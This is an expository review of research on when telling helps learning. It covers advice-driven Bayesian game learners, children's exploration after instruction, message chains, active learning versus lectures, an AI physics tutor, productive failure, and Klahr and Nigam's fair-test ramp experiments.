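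P(T) is the theory's probability before any evidence. It is higher for simpler games, because the program sets the chance that any two colours affect each other at only one in four.

P(E | T) is the probability of the program's experiences if the theory were true. Every theory is a playable game, so the program can replay its moves in that game 20 times and count how often the same things happen.

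P(L | T) is the probability that a person who believed the theory would write this message. The program gets this number from a language model, which is given the theory's rules and calculates the probability of producing the same words. The probability of any exact sentence is tiny, but only the differences between theories matter.

A game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible theories, far too many to check. The program keeps 20 theories and repeatedly changes one rule in each, usually keeping the change if the new theory explains the evidence better. It also uses the message to help choose which changes to try.

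Suppose a player is wondering only whether yellow kills, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The player then reads "avoid yellow". An earlier player would write this with probability 0.6 if yellow does kill, and with probability 0.05 if it doesn't, perhaps by mistake. The two products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the probability that yellow kills rises to

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75

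Now the player brushes against a yellow square and survives. Suppose this has a probability of 0.05 if yellow kills, because the player may have misjudged the contact, and 0.95 if yellow is harmless. The products are 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 and 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375, and the probability falls to

0.0375 / (0.0375 + 0.2375) ≈ 0.14

One touch has more than cancelled the warning, and a second harmless touch would bring the probability below 0.01.

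The 0.05 reflects how much the player trusts advice. A player who has met many careless advisers might think that people warn against harmless colours 30 per cent of the time. The same message would then raise the probability only to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) ≈ 0.33. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their program needs a better way to judge whether advice is reliable.

The order of the evidence does not change the result of the calculation. A player who touches yellow first and reads the warning afterwards also ends up at 0.14. If the order of telling and experience matters to a learner like this, it is because advice changes what the learner does next, and therefore what experience they can learn from.

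### Advice that stops people looking

A player who obeys the warning never touches yellow. Nothing else that happens on the screen is more likely under one theory than the other, so the probability stays at 0.75 for the rest of the game, whether or not the warning was true. True warnings are valuable for the same reason, because people can obey them without testing them. Colas and colleagues begin with the example of a forager who hears that red mushrooms with white spots are deadly and does well never to check, but a player with 15 lives risks little by checking.

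In *avoidGeorge*, one of the games in the experiment, players have to stop an enemy from turning all the green squares purple. One person and one run of the program received a message that wrongly described green as dangerous. Neither touched green in their first three attempts, while other players touched it five times on average. They behaved as the formula predicts, though two players are only an illustration.

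Even true instruction can have this effect if it is incomplete. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschool children a toy made of plastic pipes that did four things: pulling a tube made it squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and two joined tubes had mirrors inside that showed the child's face. For one group, an adult announced "This is how my toy works!" and demonstrated the squeak. For a second group, she did the same but then broke off to deal with something she had forgotten. For a third, she set off the squeak as if by accident, and for a fourth, she only looked at the toy. Each child then played alone. The table gives the averages.

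| What the adult did | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Made it squeak by accident | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Only looked at the toy | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues think the children were reasoning sensibly. A helpful adult who knew that the toy also lit up would have shown them, so her silence is evidence that it does nothing else. Suppose a child thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the toy has other functions, and that a teacher who knew of any would keep quiet about them one time in ten. If the teacher shows only the squeak, the chance falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04. If an adult makes the toy squeak by accident, she isn't choosing what to show, so the chance stays at 0.3.

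In another experiment with 64 children, the adult taught someone else while the child watched. Children who saw her teach another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, and those who saw her teach their own parent found 1.31. The children may have assumed that a lesson for another child would suit them too, but that an adult might need to hear different things. They may also have paid less attention to a lesson for their parent, although they seemed to learn about the squeak equally well in both cases.

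The effect depends on how the teaching happens. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a similar toy. When an adult demonstrated a function and said that this was how to play with the toy, children then tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action. When children found a function themselves and the adult then used the same words, they tried 5.8, which was not reliably fewer than children tried without any teaching. Both groups spent about half their time on the function the adult had pointed out, so they had taken in the lesson. The result is not clear-cut, because teaching reduced the variety of actions overall when Zsoldos and Király pooled the groups. They also replaced ten children who found no function when left to explore, which shows a drawback of waiting for discovery.

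According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture*, verbal teaching probably leads learners by default to copy faithfully and experiment little, but teachers can change this by making their intention clear. Children copy pointless steps more faithfully when told "this is how we do it" than when told that one particular person always does it that way.

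### Passing messages along a chain

Most advice comes from people who have only partly worked things out. To imitate this, Colas and colleagues arranged copies of their program in chains of ten. Each copy had two lives in a game, then wrote a message for the next copy. The program mastered two of the ten games in the first generation. In the other eight, later generations did better than the first, and in some of these the program had almost mastered the game by the second generation.

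In *relational* and *plaqueAttack*, later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In *relational*, a single wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so a player who knows all the rules can still lose both lives. In *plaqueAttack*, players can survive by shooting the attackers or by winning back damaged bases. Colas and colleagues say that a message can describe only one of these strategies and may keep the next player from trying the other.

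The program's advice could also mislead readers because it describes only the theory the program rates most likely. Readers can't tell a rule it has tested many times from one that is little more than a guess, whereas a human player can mark a guess by writing "I think".

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, had earlier run ten such chains of eight people each. Each person played ten games with two lives per game. The text box where they wrote their message already contained the one they had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. The first players won almost 20 levels in total, and each later generation won about 1.5 more. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Descriptions of particular rules and moves helped the next player most, while admissions of ignorance had no clear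 benefit.

Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had completed. The next player could often still complete it, because the struggling player had left most of the message unchanged. Like Malfatti's teacher Lilith, who passed on a theory she did not believe, these players passed on advice they could not carry out. The program's chains lacked this safeguard because each copy wrote its message from scratch.

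Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone, with unlimited lives. In most games, a chain got about as far as one person did with the same total number of lives, so eight strangers sharing 16 lives learned roughly as much as one person did in 16. The same games tended to be slow or quick to learn for both, with a correlation of 0.87. Little seems to have been lost when players wrote down what they had learned. The messages spared later players the deaths of earlier ones, but somebody still had to make each discovery, and the chain as a whole needed no less experience than an individual.

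The comparison is rough because each new player in a chain had to start from the first level, while people playing alone could continue from the last level they had reached. People with unlimited lives also had less reason to be careful with them.

### Showing and telling

A player could write "yellow kills you" because the reader would see the same yellow. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested what happens when teacher and learner see different things. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects, whose colour and shape determined how many points they were worth. All the teachers could see the points, but only some could also see the colours and shapes. After each of the ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner written messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The table gives the learners' average final scores.

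| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours didn't improve scores on average. Those teachers wrote messages like "top left corner is the best", which was true of the round just finished but didn't help in the next one. The demonstrators mostly just played as well as they could, and the learner could see which colours and shapes they collected.

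Demonstration had its own weakness. Pink circles were the most valuable objects for half the players, but only learners who got written advice from teachers who shared their view valued that combination as highly as they should have. Learners who watched demonstrations picked up the cruder idea that circles are good. A learner who sees the teacher collect a pink circle can't tell whether the colour, the shape or both made it worth collecting. Augustine's son raised the same difficulty about teaching someone what walking is by getting up and walking.

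*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a larger study with nearly the same title, tested how this weakness grows as the lesson gets harder. In it, 208 pairs played a similar game with rules of different complexity. A simple rule might be that blue objects are good, and a harder one that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good. Demonstrations and words both taught the simple rule well, but the advantage of words grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who had only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

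In a further experiment with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues again hid the colours and shapes from some teachers. This made teaching in words much less effective, especially for the harder rule, but did not affect demonstration. Demonstrators said the harder rule was easy to teach, while their learners said it was hard to learn. When teachers used words and could see what their learners saw, both said it was easy. A good sentence spares the learner from having to infer the rule, provided that the teacher knows which features the learner can see.

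People already share thousands of words, which could explain why words did so well. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) removed that advantage by training pairs of neural networks that shared no language. The teacher network either developed its own code of arbitrary symbols or chose two examples to show the student. Examples worked better for teaching new sets of point values when there were three colours and three shapes, but the code worked better when there were four or more of each.

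The code also worked better than examples when the teacher knew little. When the teacher had trained on only 5 per cent of the possible sets of values, students who received code scored well above chance, while students who saw examples did no better than chance. That teacher used only two messages, so each must have stood for something general, perhaps that red and blue are usually good. Networks are a doubtful guide to people, but the result suggests that words are useful for complicated lessons partly because they leave out detail.

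These tasks demanded little physical skill. Sumers and colleagues note that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport rely heavily on showing, even though they have large technical vocabularies. For fast games like *aliens*, watching a good player might help more than reading a message, but a learner would still have to practise. The 2020 study proposes starting with demonstrations and then correcting the details in words. Schwartz and Bransford's psychology students learned in much the same order, studying the data before they heard the lecture.

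## Lectures in university courses

Unlike a message about a video game, which takes seconds to read, a university lecture usually lasts an hour or more and often covers things its listeners have never encountered. Lecturing is still the dominant way to teach science and engineering, according to *Use of a specific set of learner-centered evidence-based teaching practices*, although many studies favour other methods. In most of these studies, teachers replaced some or all of the lecture with activities. In a few other experiments, they kept the lecture and changed what students did before it, which tests more directly when telling works.

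### Replacing part of the lecture

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis by Freeman, Eddy and colleagues (2014), *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics*, which averaged the results of 225 studies of undergraduate courses. Each study compared traditional lectures, in which the teacher talked continuously and students did little except take notes, with classes that had at least some active learning. The paper defines active learning as activities or discussion in class, as opposed to "passively listening to an expert".

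In the 158 studies that measured test scores, students in courses with active learning scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on average than students in lecture courses. Freeman and colleagues estimate that an improvement of that size would raise exam scores by about 6 per cent and a typical grade from B− to B. The other 67 studies measured how many students failed, usually counting a D or a withdrawal as a failure. The failure rate was 33.8 per cent with lectures and 21.8 per cent with active learning.

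The advantage of active learning was larger on concept inventories than on exams written by the teachers. A concept inventory is a standard test designed to reveal common misconceptions, such as the idea that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it moving. Students can pass many ordinary exams by applying memorised procedures, as the candidate Feynman watched did, so active learning may help most with understanding. But researchers also check concept inventories more carefully than most teachers check their exams, and a better test shows any difference more clearly.

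Studies that assigned students to classes at random, or taught every student both ways, had an average effect of 0.51, though there were only 16 of them. Unpublished failures probably don't explain the result either, since it would take 114 missing studies with no effect to bring the average down to 0.20. But the teachers who tried active learning had all volunteered, and Freeman and colleagues do not know whether unwilling teachers would do as well.

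The results do not show that people learn little from lectures, since two thirds of the students in lecture courses passed. Freeman and colleagues also looked only at what happened in class, and students in both kinds of course presumably learned from textbooks and homework as well.

### What counts as active learning

Carl Wieman, a Nobel laureate in physics, responded to the meta-analysis by calling lectures "the pedagogical equivalent of bloodletting". In *Quotation Accuracy Matters*, Martella, Yatcilla and colleagues (2021) examined 1,090 articles that cite the meta-analysis and compared each claim about lectures or active learning with what Freeman and colleagues had written. The original supported 48 per cent of the statements and did not support 26 per cent. The rest dealt with other matters, such as definitions. About 35 per cent of the articles contained at least one unsupported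 claim.

The most common mistake was to cite the meta-analysis as evidence for one method, such as the flipped class, in which students first study the material at home and then practise in class. The average covers too many methods to support such a claim, from courses where students spent 10 to 15 per cent of class time answering questions with handheld voting devices (clickers) to studio courses with no lectures. Martella and colleagues also point out that Freeman and colleagues found lectures less effective than active learning, not ineffective.

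Most active-learning courses still spend at least a fifth of class time or half an hour a week on lecturing. Freeman and colleagues describe the better approach as "ask, don't tell", but researchers usually compare lecturing alone with lecturing combined with other activities.

The lectures are poorly defined too, since nearly half of the articles behind the meta-analysis do not explain what the teacher did in them. About 88 per cent of the articles compared existing classes or different years, so the students may have differed from the start, and in 46 per cent the two groups had different teachers. A teacher who takes the trouble to adopt a new method may also prepare better than a colleague who doesn't.

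Newer studies give a similar average. *Active learning's impact on student course performance in STEM* covers 134 studies with exam scores, published from 2010 onwards, and reports an effect of 0.52. Students did better in courses where they spent at least two thirds of class time on activities. *The Impact of Active Learning on Student Course Performance in STEM* reports no benefit from small amounts of active learning. It was presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026 and is apparently based on the same work. If the finding about small amounts is right, teachers who follow the usual advice to begin with one or two small changes may see no improvement. Two types of active learning, studio classes and worksheets, also showed no benefit.

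Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues (2025), in *Relative benefits of different active learning methods to conceptual physics learning*, compared four well-known methods directly. Their study, which appeared in *Nature Physics* in 2026, covered 31 introductory physics and astronomy courses at 28 American institutions:

- In Peer Instruction, students answer a clicker question alone, discuss it with their neighbours and answer again before the teacher explains.
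- In the Investigative Science Learning Environment (ISLE), small groups observe an experiment, try to explain it, and design new experiments to test their explanations.
- In Tutorials, groups fill in worksheets that bring out common misconceptions and help correct them.
- In SCALE-UP, groups solve problems and do laboratory work around large tables.

Students took a concept inventory at the beginning and end of the course. The researchers watched 114 hours of video and recorded what the teacher and students were doing in every two-minute interval. For each method, the table gives the average gain and the kind of class the videos mostly showed.

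| Method | Gain | What the class mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Instruction | 0.58 | Listened to a lecture with clicker questions |
| ISLE | 0.61 | Listened to a lecture, or filled in worksheets |
| Tutorials | 0.90 | Filled in worksheets |
| SCALE-UP | 1.24 | Did other group work |

Each gain is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the students' individual improvements. None of the courses served as a lecture-only comparison, so these figures do not measure how much better each method is than lecturing and cannot be compared with Freeman's 0.47.

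The gain for SCALE-UP was reliably larger than those for Peer Instruction and ISLE. But when Sundstrom and colleagues grouped the courses by the teaching shown in the videos instead of by named method, the gains ranged only from 0.60 to 0.95, and those differences could be due to chance. Students still gained 0.68 in courses where the teacher lectured most of the time. These results therefore don't establish that students learn more when their teacher talks less. The same researchers report in *Beyond named methods* that learning did not vary with the type of teaching they observed.

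Something else about the SCALE-UP courses may therefore explain part of their success. Experienced teachers may be more likely to choose a method that requires redesigning the whole course, and Sundstrom and colleagues did not ask how experienced the teachers were. Adrienne Traxler, one of the researchers, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Study* (2026) that they found a correlation between activity and learning but cannot yet explain it.

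The two newest sources also contradict each other. The largest gains in physics came from SCALE-UP, a studio method, and Tutorials, which consist of worksheets, but the meta-analysis found no benefit from studio classes or worksheets. Adding activities to lectures clearly helps on average, but it is much less clear which activities a teacher should add or how much of the lecture to keep.

### Trying a problem before hearing the solution

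Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, avoided many of these problems by teaching each lesson in two forms. They randomly assigned 149 students in Harvard's introductory physics courses to two groups for two classes in the twelfth week of term. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group had active learning while the other had a lecture. The groups swapped for the second class, on fluids.

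Both classes used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the teacher explained how to solve each problem while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the teacher walked around asking questions and helping. The teacher then presented the same solution the lecture group had received.

After each class, the students took a 12-question multiple-choice test written by a researcher who had seen only a list of what they were supposed to learn. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class.

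Even in the active class, the teacher talked for about half the time, and everyone eventually heard the full solution. So these students learned better from being told the solution after they had tried the problem. The lecture group had no attempt, discussion, or questions from the teacher, so any of these may have helped.

The students thought they had learned more from the lecture. Their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" was 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class. They also said they would rather have all their physics classes taught like the lecture. In interviews described in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some students called the active class "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

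Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistake effort for a sign that they are learning badly, while a fluent lecture makes a subject feel easy. Lau and colleagues' Mandarin speakers were also confident that they had understood each other when they hadn't, and Matuschak says the same of readers. Universities often judge teachers by asking students how much they have learned, so a fluent lecturer could get excellent ratings even if students learn less from the lectures than from a colleague's awkward group work.

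The experiment lasted only two classes, and the students took the tests immediately afterward. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report that people who hear a superstar lecturer will have forgotten the lecture an hour later, but his experiment did not measure forgetting. The lecture was also closer to pure lecturing than the students were used to, since their regular teacher included occasional quizzes and questions. The experiment does not show whether a lecturer who paused occasionally for questions could have achieved much of the same benefit.

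### An AI tutor

In a class of any size, some students are still working on a problem when the teacher begins to explain it, and others finished long ago. A private tutor can wait for each student. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could do the same. The study's 194 students were taking a physics course at Harvard in autumn 2023. They had two lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Each student took one lesson in an active-learning class with experienced teachers and the other alone with the chatbot.

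The researchers gave the tutor worked solutions to the problems and told it to reveal only one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much from it as from the class, in less time, and they felt more engaged. Miller said in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) that she found this shocking, because the course was already "very, very well taught". The final version of the study appeared as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025).

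The tutor taught mostly in written words, yet it did better than a class built around activity. This makes it harder to blame words for the poor results of lectures. A lecturer has to decide in advance what to explain, in what order and how fast. With the tutor, students could try a step, ask about the part that confused them and get an explanation of that part, much as the slave boy in the *Meno* heard Socrates's objection to an answer right after giving it.

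The study covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards, so it cannot show whether the knowledge lasted or whether an AI tutor could teach a whole course. Kestin and colleagues recommend the tutor for introducing difficult material, so that students can spend class time on projects and harder problems. They used a 2023 model, and today's models are much more capable. But their results apply to a tutor that physics teachers had carefully set up. A student who asks an ordinary chatbot for the answer may get all of it at once, without having to try anything.

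### Preparing students for a lecture

Deslauriers' students tried each problem a few minutes before hearing the solution. Schwartz and Bransford gave the lecture days after the experience, then tested students on something new about a week later. Their three experiments, described at the beginning, are therefore a better test of deep knowledge, although they involved far fewer students.

Schwartz and Bransford started from the observation that people can understand a sentence without noticing how little they have understood. Everyone understands that a dressmaker used scissors to cut some cloth. An expert also pictures a heavy pair with one hole large enough for two or three fingers, and off-centre blades so that the lower one can rest on the table. Someone who compared these scissors with barber's scissors and nail scissors would start to notice such features and wonder what they are for.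 They call examples chosen for this purpose contrasting cases.

An earlier experiment showed the effect with an unfamiliar alphabet. Some adults spent ten minutes comparing the letters, and others spent twelve minutes copying them. Those who had compared the letters then learned the letters' names faster than those who had copied them. The copying group took as long as people who had never seen the letters.

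Schwartz and Bransford's contrasting cases were simplified results from real experiments on memory. In one, seven people read a story about John's visit to the doctor and wrote down what they remembered. Only one mentioned the four chairs in the waiting room and nobody mentioned the coat hanger John used, but all seven remembered that he had forgotten his wallet or money. Students had to find such patterns in what people had written and graph them, with no explanation in the materials. A later lecture explained that people remember events that get in the way of a goal, such as John forgetting the wallet he needed to pay.

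A second set of cases used a baffling passage about balloons, an electric wire and a closed window. The passage makes sense only with a picture of a man serenading a woman at a high window through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. People who had seen the picture first remembered more of the passage and put it in their own words. The others tended to repeat whole sentences from the beginning or end.

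For the final test, students read about an experiment they had not seen before. Twenty people would read a vague passage about arranging items into groups, and ten of them would also see the title, "Washing Clothes". The students had to predict what each group would remember. One sentence in the passage was "Red problems are the worst." A student who understood why everyone remembered the wallet could predict that readers with the title would remember this sentence, because red clothes can ruin a white wash. The question did not mention wallets or obstacles, so students had to think of the idea themselves. They got a point for each of eight concepts they used in a specific, correct prediction.

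### Knowing the statement and using it

In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates prepared for the lecture by analysing the raw results for one set of cases and reading a description of the other set that pointed out the patterns. Half analysed the doctor's visit and half the balloons. Then they all heard the same hour-long lecture about both. Twenty-one were present for the test a week later.

The students also marked eight statements as true or false, including one about whether people remember obstacles when they recall a familiar kind of event. They averaged 93 per cent, and did about equally well however they had prepared. In their predictions, though, they mainly used the concepts whose cases they had analysed, and their true-or-false scores did not predict which concepts they could use. A teacher who gave only the true-or-false test would have missed this and concluded that the lecture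 had worked.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that whether telling seems to work can depend on the test. Students could recognise a correct statement about memory, but many didn't think of it when they needed it, just as Feynman's students didn't think of Brewster's angle when they looked at the bay. They took no test beforehand, so some of the 93 per cent may reflect common sense rather than the lecture, but many still failed to apply what they evidently knew.

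Every student had analysed one set of cases, and this helped them mainly with the concepts those cases illustrated, so the analysis seems to have taught them more than how to read the results of an experiment. Students did both the analysis and the reading at home, so they may have spent longer on the analysis. Schwartz and Bransford tried to rule this out in the later experiments.

### Why the analysis helped

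People remember things better if they produce them themselves. Someone who completes the word in "FAST, R-P-D" is more likely to remember "RAPID" than someone who simply reads it. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and it might explain why students who found a pattern in the data could use it later.

The second experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Eighteen graduate students analysed one set of cases and then read a chapter explaining the concepts. For the other set, they read a chapter and wrote a summary of two or three pages. They reported spending an average of one and a half to two hours on each task. Times varied widely, but neither task took reliably longer. Schwartz and Bransford then checked which concepts each student had noted in the graphs or the summary.

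Students seem to have gained from analysing the data even when they missed a pattern and first met the concept in the chapter. They used such concepts 44 per cent of the time. Students who wrote summaries used the concepts they had included 26 per cent of the time, and those they had left out only 11 per cent. This suggests that the benefit of the analysis was not limited to remembering what they had produced.

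Stating the idea was therefore neither necessary nor enough. Schwartz and Bransford think comparing cases taught students what to look for in such experiments. When these students read in the chapter about a pattern they had overlooked, they could see what it meant and how it differed from the others. The summarisers could pick out the important sentences without making those distinctions.

These percentages are based on very few predictions. The 18 students missed a little over one concept each in their analyses, so the 44 per cent is about ten predictions out of 23, and a few different answers would change it considerably. The gap between 44 and 11 per cent is suggestive, but the overall advantage of analysing over summarising is better supported because it is based on all the students' predictions.

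The third experiment controlled the time students spent by having them do everything in class. All 36 first learned about the balloon passage by analysing the cases and hearing a lecture, which let Schwartz and Bransford check that the groups were equally able. The students then split into the three groups described earlier for the doctor's visit.

Each group had 12 students with four concepts to use, so it could make 48 predictions. Students who had analysed and then listened made 21, those who had summarised and listened made seven, and those who had only analysed made eight. Yet the students who had summarised and listened had been told the concepts twice. A week before the test, they had noted 67 per cent of the concepts in their written work, more than any other group, compared with 52 per cent for those who analysed and then listened.

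The result is just as much a problem for the view that knowledge can come only from experience. Students who analysed the data twice did badly even on patterns they had found. They could see that everyone remembered the wallet, but without an explanation they had no reason to expect people to remember a sentence about red laundry. The lecture provided a general idea that would have been difficult to discover from a page of results. Students who both analysed the data and heard the lecture made 21 predictions, against 15 for the other two groups combined, which suggests that each part made the other more useful.

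Still, the best group missed more than half of the possible predictions. All three experiments were about human memory, which students already have a lifetime of experience with, and Schwartz and Bransford wrote the materials themselves. They suggest that students who know less about a subject would need simpler cases to avoid getting lost in unimportant differences.

Schwartz and Bransford therefore suggest that lecturers present an example like the crime in a detective story, then use the idea to solve it. Most lecturers instead state the idea first and illustrate it with an example. The detective-story approach works only if the audience already knows the details of the crime, because any solution will seem to fit if they have only a vague impression of it.

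### Does the order matter?

None of the three experiments included students who heard the lecture first and analysed the cases afterwards. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues made something close to that comparison in their 2011 study of adolescents. In one lesson on density, the contrasting cases were pictures of clowns packed into buses of different sizes. Half of the 128 pupils learned the formula for density and then practised it on the pictures. The others had to invent their own measure of how crowded each bus was before they learned the formula.

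The two groups later used the formulas equally well in ordinary word problems. But the pupils who had tried to invent a measure were better at noticing that density is a ratio, and they more often used a ratio in a seemingly unrelated topic, such as the stiffness of a spring. The pupils who already had the formula could divide one number by the other without considering why. In a second experiment with 120 pupils, both high and low achievers benefited from inventing first.

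These pupils differed in their tasks as well as the order of events, since some invented a measure and others practised a formula. Pupils can also practise thoughtfully. But the experiments show that a test of ordinary word problems can miss the harm done by explaining too early.

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, calls a related method productive failure. Students try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how, and usually fail. The teacher then compares their attempts with the correct solution and explains what each attempt leaves out. Socrates also thought early mistakes could help someone learn, and told Meno that the slave boy was better off for having given two wrong answers.

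*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies between students who tried problems before instruction and students who received instruction first. Those who tried problems first did better by an average of 0.36 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). That would put the average student in this group above about 64 per cent of those who received instruction first. The advantage reached 0.58 standard deviations in studies that followed Kapur's design most closely.

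Contrary to the average result, pupils in the second to fifth grades did better with instruction first, which is relevant to the dispute over explicit instruction in schools. So did students learning general skills not tied to one subject. Each study supplied about three of the 166 comparisons, often with the same students, so the evidence is weaker than 166 separate studies would provide. Sinha and Kapur also estimated the effect without publication bias and got 0.87, more than twice the original figure. Such corrections usually make an effect smaller, because journals tend to prefer positive results, so the lower figure seems safer to rely on. Kapur also developed the method he was evaluating, although other researchers ran many of the studies.

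All these students received an explanation at some point, so the meta-analysis is evidence about when to tell people things, not whether to. Most of the comparison groups received their instruction in one block and practised afterwards. A good active-learning course already mixes short explanations with problems, so productive failure might add little to it. *DIY productive failure* describes a test of this in a large university biology course, where the comparison group had active-learning classes that teachers had improved over several years. Students who struggled with the problems before instruction still did better than this group. But the researchers found only one earlier study that had compared productive failure with teaching that gave students guidance and feedback as they worked.

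## Teaching children to design a fair experiment

In Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis, pupils in the second to fifth grades learned more when the teacher explained first. The best-known classroom evidence for telling comes from children of about the same age, who were learning to test whether something makes a difference by changing that one thing and keeping everything else the same. Psychologists call this the control-of-variables strategy, and an experiment that follows it is called a fair test.

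### Why the ramps don't correct a bad experiment

In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, Klahr and Nigam (2004) gave children two wooden ramps and asked what affects how far a ball rolls. On each ramp, the child could make the slope steep or shallow, the surface rough or smooth, and the run long or short, and could choose a rubber ball or a golf ball. To test steepness fairly, a child has to make one slope steep and the other shallow, and keep the surface, run and ball the same on both ramps. If the steep ramp is also the smooth one, researchers call the experiment confounded, because the surface might explain any difference in how far the balls roll.

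Four variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to set up a ramp, and 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs of different set-ups. Each set-up differs from four others in only one variable, so 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 of the pairs are fair tests. A child who picked a pair at random would get a fair test 32/120 ≈ 27 per cent of the time.

However, it would usually test the wrong variable, since only eight of the 120 pairs are fair tests of steepness. Even a child who makes one slope steep and the other shallow, but leaves the other three settings to chance, will match all three only one time in eight. Before any teaching, the children in the study designed a fair test about one time in five.

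Practice would help more if children could tell from the results that a comparison was unfair, but they can't. Suppose a steep slope adds 40 centimetres to the roll, a smooth surface adds 20, and the run and the ball make no difference. The ball then rolls farther on the steep ramp every time, whatever else the child changes. A child testing steepness gets the right answer even from unfair comparisons and therefore has no reason to look for a better method.

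A child who tests the effect of a ramp's surface but leaves the slope to chance gets the wrong answer a quarter of the time, when the smooth ramp is shallow and the rough one is steep. The conflicting results might make the child doubt the method, or just conclude that smoothness helps on some days. A player in one of Colas and colleagues' video games got clearer feedback, losing a life on touching a deadly colour.

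### Instruction and discovery compared

The 112 children were aged eight to ten and came from four schools. Each began by designing four experiments, two on steepness and two on the length of the run. Klahr and Nigam had randomly assigned the children to one of two conditions. In the instruction condition, the experimenter set up more experiments, some fair and some confounded, asked whether each would let the child "tell for sure" that a variable mattered, and then explained why it would or wouldn't. In the discovery condition, children went on designing experiments about the same two variables, with no explanations, guiding questions or feedback. Both groups handled the ramps about the same amount.

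All the children then designed four more experiments, two of them about the surface, which the lesson had not covered. Klahr and Nigam counted three fair tests out of four as mastery, and left out eight children who had designed four fair tests at the start. In the instruction condition, 40 of the 52 children (77 per cent) mastered the rule, compared with 12 of 52 (23 per cent) in the discovery condition. Among children who had begun with one fair test or none, 69 per cent mastered it in the instruction condition and 15 per cent in the discovery condition.

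The test so far closely resembled the lesson. Critics of earlier studies had objected that children taught this way learn a narrow procedure and will not recognise a flaw in a realistic piece of research. Klahr and Nigam also quote Piaget's view that teaching children too early what they could have discovered themselves keeps them from understanding it completely. To test these claims, a different experimenter, who did not know how each child had learned, showed the children two science-fair posters a week later. Each described a badly flawed experiment, one on whether the number of holes in a ping-pong ball affects how far a catapult throws it, and the other on whether boys or girls have better memories. The children suggested improvements, and the table gives the average number of valid criticisms per child.

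| Children | Number | All valid criticisms | Without those about controlling variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the rule at the start | 8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Mastered it by discovery | 12 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Mastered it through instruction | 40 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Did not master it, discovery | 40 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Did not master it, instruction | 12 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

Children who had mastered the rule found more flaws than those who had not. The differences between children who had mastered it in the two ways were small enough to be due to chance. Klahr and Nigam conclude that what children learn matters more than how they learn it.

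The result is a real problem for Piaget's view, but it is weaker evidence than the mastery figures. Only 12 children had discovered the rule, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for them. Those 12 were also probably unusually able, since most children in their position failed. That makes the instructed children's scores more impressive, but it also means ability may explain why the children who mastered the rule did better on the posters.

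Averaging over all the children in each condition avoids this problem, because chance alone decided which condition each child was in. The 52 children in the instruction condition made about 11.5 valid criticisms each, and the 52 in the discovery condition made about 10.2. Without the criticisms about controlling variables, the averages were 7.0 and 6.6. Both differences could be due to chance. Instruction more than tripled the number of children who could design a fair test. It did not clearly make them better at judging posters, but there is no sign that it made them worse.

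Klahr and Nigam deliberately made the two conditions as different as they could. The children in the discovery condition received no questions or comments, and few teachers who favour discovery would give so little help, so the experiment does not show that instruction is better than discovery with some help. The instructed children had also tried to design four experiments before anyone explained anything, as in methods that put problem solving before a lecture. Their success is evidence for combining explanation with practical work, and reciting the rule alone might not have achieved it.

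### What lasts after the lesson

The posters came only a week after the lesson. According to Klahr and Nigam, children who received similar instruction in an earlier experiment by Zhe Chen and Klahr still did better than others seven months later, on a test of experimental design that looked quite unlike the original task.

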